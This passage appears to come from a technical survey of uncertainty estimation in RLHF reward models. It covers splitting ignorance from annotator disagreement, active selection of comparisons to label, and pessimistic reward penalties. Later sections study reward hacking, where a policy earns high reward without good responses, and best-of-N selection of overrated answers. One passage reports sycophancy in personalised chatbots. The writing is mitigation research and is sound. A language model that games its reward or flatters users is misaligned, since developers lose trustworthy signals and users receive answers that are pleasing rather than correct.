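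Training on disagreement helps on this test. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, predicted randomness correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.785 when the model learned from disagreement labels and at 0.523 when it didn't. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect divisive pairs reached an AUROC of at most about 0.65.

### PURM's two experiments

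Sun and colleagues ran the second and third tests on their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM), which outputs a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response. They reversed different shares of the comparisons in four public preference datasets and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them for 2,000 steps. Their measure of uncertainty, the average overlap between reward distributions, rose until half of the comparisons were reversed, then fell. Total uncertainty should follow this pattern, because a model trained mostly on reversed labels can predict the reversed preference confidently. Two baselines, an ensemble of five Bradley-Terry models and a model with several reward heads, didn't show the pattern.

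The test on unfamiliar inputs compared RewardBench's Chat category with five other datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's overlap was higher on the unfamiliar data, while the baselines gave similar uncertainty across all the datasets.

PURM's overlap is a single number that rises in both experiments, so a developer who sees a high overlap can't tell whether the labels conflict or the topic is new. Sun and colleagues conclude that PURM recognises both kinds of uncertainty, but the experiments show at most that it detects total uncertainty, which is the problem de Jong and colleagues describe.

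The learned standard deviations may not even contribute to the first result. Suppose that two responses always have a standard deviation of 1 and that their margin follows the Bradley-Terry formula, starting from a preference probability of 0.9:

| Share of labels reversed | Margin | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | −1.05 | 0.87 |
| 100% | −2.2 | 0.55 |

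The overlap rises and falls even though the standard deviations stay the same. One would find the flipped labels just as well by using an ordinary reward model's predicted probability.

The ensemble's disagreement is supposed to measure ignorance, so its weak response to flipped labels isn't a failure. Its weak response to unfamiliar data is more worrying, but Sun and colleagues measured disagreement on individual rewards, where arbitrary offsets between ensemble members can hide real differences. The Chat category is also a poor reference point. Most of its pairs have a clearly better response, and PURM gets 96% of them right, so the rewards there are probably spread further apart than in a dataset of similar answers, which alone would lower the overlap.

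A better experiment would combine the two changes by training four models, with or without flipped labels and with or without mathematics in the training data, and testing them all on mathematics. It would report two numbers for each, such as PURM's variance and the disagreement among several copies of PURM. If the method works, the first number should depend mainly on the flipped labels and the second mainly on the missing mathematics.

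### Correlated estimates in image benchmarks

Most evidence about whether existing methods separate the two uncertainties comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested 19 methods, twelve of which output a distribution over class probabilities that the entropy formula can split into estimates of ignorance and randomness. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve on the ImageNet dataset, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. Mucsányi et al. attribute a correlation of at most 0.45 on ImageNet to the data, because ambiguous images are rarer there and therefore harder to learn, and attribute the rest to the formulas.

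Mucsányi and colleagues also compared uncertainty estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. One exception was a method that measures how far an image lies from the training data. It was good at detecting corrupted images, but its estimates were almost unrelated to human disagreement. Its estimates also had a correlation of only 0.15 with those of an ordinary classifier, so the researchers suggest building the two estimates separately instead of splitting one distribution.

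*Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) found a similar link in an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. Estimated ignorance rose steadily with estimated randomness, and it wasn't systematically higher for photographs of house numbers, even though the training set contained nothing like them.

De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is a poor test, because accurate estimates must be correlated if the true uncertainties are. This objection is even stronger for preference labels. Suppose that ignorance makes up one fifth of the label variance $m(1-m)$ on every comparison, where $m$ is the model's prediction. Accurate estimates of ignorance and randomness are $0.2\,m(1-m)$ and $0.8\,m(1-m)$, which are perfectly correlated. Among comparisons with the same $m$, the total variance is fixed, so any two estimates that add up to it have a correlation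 of −1, however inaccurate they are.

Their own benchmark therefore varies the amount of training data and the share of random labels, and measures which estimates respond. Each method's score is the average of two errors in consistency and two in orthogonality, so a perfect method scores 0. Across four small datasets, methods using the entropy split averaged between 0.36 and 0.46, and methods predicting a variance for each class score averaged between 0.51 and 0.73. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the ignorance estimate passed both tests. The randomness estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, but also correlated strongly (0.95) with the accuracy changes caused by dataset size.

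On CIFAR-10, ensembles of three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights did much worse than networks trained from scratch, with an error of 0.55 compared with 0.33. Each estimate had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the kind of uncertainty it was not meant to measure. Ensembles of reward models may have the same problem, because their members usually share a pretrained language model.

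### The dispute over the measures

Wimmer and colleagues blame the measures themselves. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have and argue that mutual information lacks several. For example, shifting the distribution of $p$ without changing its shape should not change the measured ignorance. But mutual information is 0.03 bits if $p$ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and 0.11 bits if $p$ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.

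The variance of $p$ is 0.01 in both cases. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes a variance split for each class, which for yes/no labels is the variance formula already used for $p$. Wimmer and colleagues also require a measure to be highest when every value of $p$ is equally likely, and neither measure meets this requirement.

One of Wimmer and colleagues' objections is mistaken. They state that mutual information can violate the rule that ignorance should grow when the distribution of $p$ spreads out around the same mean, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats this. Entropy is a concave function of $p$, so spreading $p$ out lowers the average entropy of a label once $p$ is known. The total entropy depends only on the mean and doesn't change, so mutual information, which is the difference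 between the two, must rise. Their example moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply to it.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, answer that uncertainty measures follow from the choice of loss, so no single set of required properties is needed. Squared error gives variance, and logarithmic loss gives entropy. Under logarithmic loss, confusing 0.8 with 1 adds more loss than confusing 0.4 with 0.6, so it makes sense that the measure changes when the probabilities all shift by the same amount. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also derives the measure from the decision and its loss.

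A more serious objection from Wimmer and colleagues is that the randomness estimate depends on what the model has learned. A model with no data should have maximal total uncertainty and maximal ignorance. If these maxima are equal and total uncertainty is the sum of ignorance and randomness, the randomness estimate must be zero, however random people's choices are. They also object that a uniform distribution over $p$ can mean either complete ignorance or knowledge that all values are equally common.

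Repeated votes resolve much of this for reward models. The distribution of $p$ can describe the actual vote frequencies among comparisons that the model treats alike, and developers can use the repeated votes to check its mean and variance. If both match, the randomness estimate is right on average across those comparisons, though it may be wrong for a particular one.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* questions the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because researchers use the two terms for at least four things: a model's uncertainty, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, the model's accuracy, and the spread of the data. It defines reducible uncertainty only after specifying a loss, a learning method and a source of new data. On this view, the strong correlations in benchmarks are a sign of inaccurate estimates from limited data. The ICLR blog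 post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* also argues that popular definitions contradict each other.

Others defend the split. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues that attributes the alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps mutual information for practical reasons, including its success in choosing which data to label, while acknowledging its drawbacks.

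Alamri and colleagues also add a third term for the gap between the model and reality. With squared error on a yes/no label, the sum is

$$(m-p)^2+\text{estimated ignorance}+\text{estimated randomness}.$$

If every ensemble member predicts 0.5 for a tax explanation that 90% of annotators prefer, the three terms are 0.16, 0 and 0.25. The first term is error that no formula for splitting the ensemble's predictions would reveal, so developers need real labels to measure it.

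### Signs of failure

One warning sign is a predicted standard deviation that closely follows the mean reward, as in the Gaussian models that Fang and colleagues trained without anchors. The link could be real, so developers should compare responses with the same predicted mean but different predicted standard deviations. If individual ratings are no more spread out for the responses with larger predicted standard deviations, the predicted standard deviation isn't measuring disagreement.

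Another sign that the separation failed is high ignorance on a kind of comparison that divides people but has plenty of labels. After 1,000 independent labels on birthday poems that the model treats alike, the ignorance variance should be about 0.00025. If the model still reports 0.05, it is probably counting disagreement among annotators as its own ignorance.

Good calibration scores can also mislead if the test labels are majority votes, which understate choice randomness. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response, a majority of five will prefer it about 84% of the time, so a correct prediction of 0.70 looks 14 points too low and a prediction of 0.84 looks perfect. Scoring against individual votes removes this bias. But a test with only one vote per comparison, as in *RewardUQ*, can check only the predicted mean, not the split between choice randomness and model ignorance.

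## Using the two uncertainties in labelling and training

Developers who can separate choice randomness from model ignorance can use the two estimates to decide which comparisons to label next and how much to rely on a high reward when training a language model. When the reward model's ignorance about a response is high, developers have reason to collect a label on it and to avoid training towards it until the label arrives. Researchers disagree about whether choice randomness should affect training.

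### Choosing comparisons by mutual information

In active learning, a model's own uncertainty decides which examples get labels. The simplest rule picks the comparisons with predictions closest to 50%. This rule can't choose between the birthday poems of case A, over which people split evenly, and the tax explanations of case B, where the preference probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. A rule called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) can, because it ranks comparisons by mutual information. For an ensemble of $K$ reward models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the score is

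$$U=H\!\Big(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(p_k).$$

The BALD score is the ignorance term of the entropy decomposition. If the ensemble's predictions reflect the two cases correctly, the score is 0 bits in case A and 0.53 bits in case B, so BALD picks case B.

Choosing the comparison whose prediction is closest to 50% can also select the wrong one. Suppose weak evidence in case B raises the probability that $p$ is 0.9 to 62.5%. The prediction is then 0.6, so this simple rule selects the poems, even though the model would learn nothing from a label there. The mutual information in case B is still 0.50 bits.

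BALD scores each comparison separately, so it overcounts the information in a batch when comparisons share the same source of uncertainty. If 100 comparisons depend on the same unknown tax rule, their scores add up to 53 bits, but there is only 1 bit of uncertainty about the rule. The first label provides 0.53 bits and the second only 0.21.

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) found this problem in practice. They trained an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model, using human comparisons of summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, BALD did no better than random selection, as Gleave and Irving had found, and only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a second score that favours prompts unlike those already in the training set. It needed 33% fewer labels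 than random selection on the Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which the training data didn't include. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with frozen models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Removing either score made the method worse, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain.

### Gains and failures since 2024

Asghari and colleagues report the largest gain, a tenfold reduction in labels, by using an ensemble of 100 heads to choose which pairs to label. One of their prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The heads' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral." A rule that selects pairs with predictions near 50% would probably have chosen the first pair. The paper also projects a thousandfold reduction at one million labels, but this is extrapolated from curves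 fitted to at most 200,000.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing which pair of responses to label, using the same prompts and responses from 30 language models. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest interval around its predicted preference probability. Double Thompson sampling is designed to pick two strong responses, each the best in a random draw from the estimated rewards. The paper's own rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to pick one good response and one bad one, while still allowing for uncertainty. The table shows gains over the starting model on RewardBench 2 for reward models, and on four other benchmarks for language models fine-tuned with DPO.

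| Selection rule | Reward model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 |

For training reward models, InfoMax beat random selection by slightly less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. For fine-tuning, it did clearly worse than random selection, probably because it tends to pair responses of similar quality, while DPO seems to learn more from a clear contrast. InfoMax favours similar responses because, for a given uncertainty about the rewards, the interval around the preference probability is widest when the expected rewards are equal. Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat those fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs.

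This experiment couldn't show the main advantage of mutual information, avoiding comparisons on which people disagree. The labels came from a language model that scored both responses and preferred the one with the higher average, so they contained almost no choice randomness. InfoMax also computes its interval from the uncertainty of each reward separately, so arbitrary offsets between ensemble members can distort the interval.

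In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) selected pairs during DPO training of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found no consistent advantage over random pairs, even though each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With a safety reward model as judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points when it trained on random pairs, because some training runs collapsed, but barely changed when it trained on selected pairs. The selection rule picks the prompts on which the language model's own responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest reward margin. This doesn't measure ignorance of human preferences, so the result is weak evidence against selecting pairs by mutual information.

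Choice randomness can help select which examples to label when the question has a right answer. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained models to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. They requested a label if the ensemble members disagreed, which they call epistemic uncertainty, or if the average prediction was below 95% confidence, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone, and matched the performance of training on all 100,000 labelled examples while using half the labels. But whether a step is correct isn't a matter of taste, so a prediction near 50% means ignorance even when every ensemble member makes it. On preference data, the second criterion would waste labels on comparisons where people's tastes differ, such as the poems.

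*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over earlier selection methods in reward-model accuracy and best-of-N sampling. Results vary, so developers should test any selection rule against random selection on their own data, counting computing time as well as labels. They should still choose at random which comparisons to label more than once.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

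The usual training objective, average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty, depends only on the mean of each response's reward distribution, so it ignores uncertainty about the reward. That would be fine if the distribution were exactly right, but in practice training favours the responses that the reward model overrates. Pessimistic methods try to counter this by lowering rewards that are uncertain.

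Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how much to lower them. Let $P$ be the estimated distribution of a response's reward. An imaginary adversary may replace $P$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays a cost for moving away from $P$. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

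To find the minimum, let $Z=\mathbb E_P[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define $Q^*(r)=P(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this definition gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\ln Z.$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The minimum is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb E_P\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

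If $P$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the expectation equals $\exp(-\mu/\beta+s^2/2\beta^2)$, and the formula becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

Two simpler rules are limits of the general formula. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can hardly move, and the result is the average reward. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary can move almost freely, and the result is the lowest reward that $P$ allows, which for an ensemble is the lowest reward that any member gives.

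Suppose four members of an ensemble give a response a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it −1. The average is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| $\beta$ | General formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

The Gaussian formula works well for large $\beta$, but at $\beta=0.1$ it gives a reward far below any member's. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because these have too few members to reveal the shape of the distribution. Developers also need to remove each member's arbitrary offset before they compute the variance, for example by subtracting its average reward over several responses to the same prompt.

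The derivation doesn't prove that pessimism is correct. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian argument without an adversary leads to almost the same formula with the opposite sign, $\mu+s^2/2\beta$, which raises uncertain rewards. They also use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the training objective for simplicity, but the two could differ.

### Which variance to subtract

The formula applies to any distribution of rewards, so developers have to decide what the distribution describes. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalty $s^2/2\beta$ is simply the variance. Take one response that people disagree about and another that is unfamiliar to the reward models:

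| | Divisive response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across people | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation across models | 0.1 | 1 |
| Penalty from human variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Penalty from model variance | 0.01 | 1 |

The trained odds are proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, so a penalty of 1 makes a response 7.4 times less likely relative to the alternatives, while a penalty of 0.01 makes it only 2% less likely. Choosing the wrong variance would therefore suppress the divisive response and let the policy exploit the reward model through the unfamiliar one. Adding the variances doesn't help, because both responses would lose 1.01.

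Hahami and colleagues require the variance to track epistemic uncertainty, but other work uses either kind. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, lists both as ways to make reward models robust. It describes the reward model by Lou and colleagues as penalising ambiguity in human data, and Bayesian reward models as penalising the model's own uncertainty.

Some penalties do not use human variance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal representations lie far from those of the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The paper justifies this with a bound on how wrong a linear reward could be in directions that the earlier responses hardly cover. The penalty does not affect a divisive poem if it resembles familiar poems, but it lowers the reward of a good response that is unusual.

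### The dispute over penalising disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the best argument for penalising choice randomness. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, set helpfulness against harmlessness. A harmful answer to such a prompt scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so a distributional reward model trained on both kinds of label gives it a wide distribution. They therefore scored responses cautiously, giving more weight to the low end of the distribution. With their categorical model, this reduced how often the jailbroken response scored higher than the alternative from 32.1% to 13.4% of cases. With an ordinary reward model, the figure was 25.1%. The experiment tested the reward models' scores, not a chatbot trained on them.

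The same paper's Pell Grant example is also the best argument against the penalty, because the grant information is worth far more to some students than to others. This creates a large variance, which the penalty treats like the variance from a dangerous answer.

The choice of formula also matters, as an example with invented utilities shows. Suppose 80% of users are in one group and 20% in another, developers know the utility of each response to each group, and $\beta$ is again 0.5.

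| Response (value to the 80%, value to the 20%) | Average | Average minus variance | General formula | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information (1, 5) | 1.80 | −0.76 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Essay tips (1.2, 0) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Risky answer (2.6, −1.4) | 1.80 | −0.76 | −0.60 | −1.4 |

The variance penalty ranks the grant information below the essay tips, even though the grant information is better on average and better for the users who get least from either response. The penalty also can't distinguish the grant information from the risky answer. The general formula can, because it mainly lowers the rewards of responses that some people find very bad. Developers who want to avoid harmful answers should therefore penalise the low end of the distribution across people rather than its variance. But this requires more than a mean and a variance for each response, and comparisons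 alone don't show how strongly people feel.

A better formula would not satisfy critics of penalties on disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that annotators can disagree because several answers are acceptable, and that even training designed for diversity can reduce these answers to one. Lowering the reward of every response that somebody dislikes would have this effect, since the safest response is usually one that nobody minds.

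Some evidence suggests that removing disagreement makes a model less safe. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings during training. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, by 0.242 on the paper's scale, followed by averaging the ratings (0.229), taking the majority vote (0.158), choosing one rating at random (0.146), and using only unanimous examples (0.039). The differences may partly reflect the amount of data, because keeping only unanimous examples leaves fewer to train on. The experiment also didn't test a reward penalty, so it is indirect evidence on this dispute.

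A milder option, described by Halpern and colleagues, is to make smaller training updates when annotators' feedback on responses to a prompt varies widely. This keeps the language model closer to its starting behaviour on those prompts, whereas a penalty pushes it away from divisive responses.

### Averaging, asking and adapting

Developers who don't want to penalise disagreement can train on the average reward. If the reward model gives two poems equal rewards, the trained language model produces them in the same proportions as before training. However, training can exaggerate a small majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two responses, which gives a reward margin of 0.41 under Bradley-Terry, and the starting model produces both equally often. The trained model then produces the majority's favourite 60% of the time with $\beta=1$, but 98% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. *AI Alignment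 From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns about this and discusses ways to limit it, such as optimising less aggressively. Developers could also train a separate language model on each function in a set of reward functions and use each model for a matching share of requests, so that the minority's preferences survive.

Asking the user is often better than guessing. If half of users always want a funny poem and half always want a tender one, the chatbot guesses correctly half the time, but it can find out which kind a user wants by asking a short question. Asking the user about the tax rule would be useless, because the user came to the chatbot for the answer. Separating the two uncertainties therefore helps a system decide when it should ask the user, as with tastes, and when it should consult a source or an expert, as with facts.

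A chatbot can also learn a user's tastes from earlier choices. One person's choices are too few to train a separate reward model, so the methods surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describe everyone with a few shared dimensions and estimate each person's position on them from a handful of preferences. If each person picks their favourite kind of poem nine times in ten, one observed choice is as informative about that person as one label is in case B.

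Adapting to the person becomes dangerous when it extends from tastes to facts. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites tests of ten leading models in which sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was one of the main failures of personalised systems. It also cites evidence that people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't. It recommends that chatbots keep disagreement visible in their answers. On a question that divides people, a chatbot could describe the main views before giving the one the user probably favours.

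### Evidence on reward hacking

Hahami and colleagues present a derivation but no training experiments. They cite 2024 experiments by Coste and colleagues in which pessimistic ensemble rules reduced reward hacking, where a language model earns high rewards without producing good responses. They also cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that taking the ensemble's lowest reward can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

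Caution can also remove much of the benefit of training. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, against ten reward models that shared a frozen base. One version of the training penalised drift more heavily on responses where the ten disagreed. A larger reward model then judged 40 language models trained with each method:

| | Average score | Standard deviation between models |
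|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Training with the uncertainty penalty | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The penalty made the results more consistent but reduced the average improvement by four-fifths. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that, under their assumptions, the cautious method is less likely than ordinary training to leave a language model worse than it started. The experiment doesn't seem to support this. If the scores are normally distributed, about 39% of the cautious models would fall below the starting average of 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The cautious method would be safer only against very bad results. About 2% of its models would score below zero, compared with 8% for ordinary training.

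*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines both uncertainties in a single discount. If an action has an estimated value $\mu$, its adjusted value is

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda\,(a\,s_{\text{model}}+b\,s_{\text{human}})},$$

where $\lambda$, $a$ and $b$ are weights. The main experiment used no language model. An agent moved around a grid in which a goal was worth 10 points and traps gave it misleading rewards of 4, with simulated annotators supplying the human variance. The discount reduced visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over 100 episodes. But the agent's average reward fell from 166 to 1.23. Most of the original reward came from the traps, so a large drop was the intention. Still, 1.23 is far below the 10 points for the goal, which suggests that the agent usually avoided the traps without completing the task.

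With equal weights, this discount would treat the divisive response and the unfamiliar response in the earlier example identically. It also makes a bad action look better when uncertainty is higher, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. The proof that the discounted value behaves sensibly assumes $\mu$ is not negative. This matters for reward models because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero point, so adding 5 to every reward could change which response this rule prefers. Subtracting a penalty instead of dividing avoids this problem.

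### When noise depends on quality

Reward hacking can occur without any training. In best-of-N sampling, considering more responses can make the chosen one worse, because a larger N makes it more likely that the highest score comes from an error. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this happens, assuming that the true reward lies within fixed limits and that each score is the true reward plus an error that doesn't depend on it. If the errors are Gaussian, the chosen response keeps improving as N grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the improvement levels off. With still heavier tails, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and the chosen response is no better than a random one.

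Picking the highest-scoring response can be worse than picking at random if the reward model's errors are largest for bad responses, even when the errors are Gaussian. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true reward of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are bad, with a true reward of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. A good response outscores a bad one 83% of the time, so the reward model looks decent. Picking the higher-scoring of two responses gives a good one 67% of the time. But among 64 responses, the highest score usually belongs to a bad response with a large positive error, and the pick is good only about 13% of the time.

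A penalty on model ignorance would solve this problem if the estimate of ignorance were accurate. With $\beta=0.5$, the good responses would lose 0.25 points and the bad ones 4, and best-of-64 would nearly always pick a good response. But if every ensemble member overrated the same bad responses, the penalty on them would be close to zero. A penalty on human disagreement wouldn't help either, because people might agree completely that these responses are bad.

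Gui and colleagues found such failures in simulations, including one in which the reward model still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time. The failures were rare in real data, occurring only in code generation across 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses per prompt. More might appear with more responses, since 32 samples give little information about the top 1% of scores. They propose checking a set of responses with known quality and limiting N if the highest-scoring ones are worse than average. This check doesn't depend on any estimate of uncertainty, so it can catch errors that every ensemble member shares.
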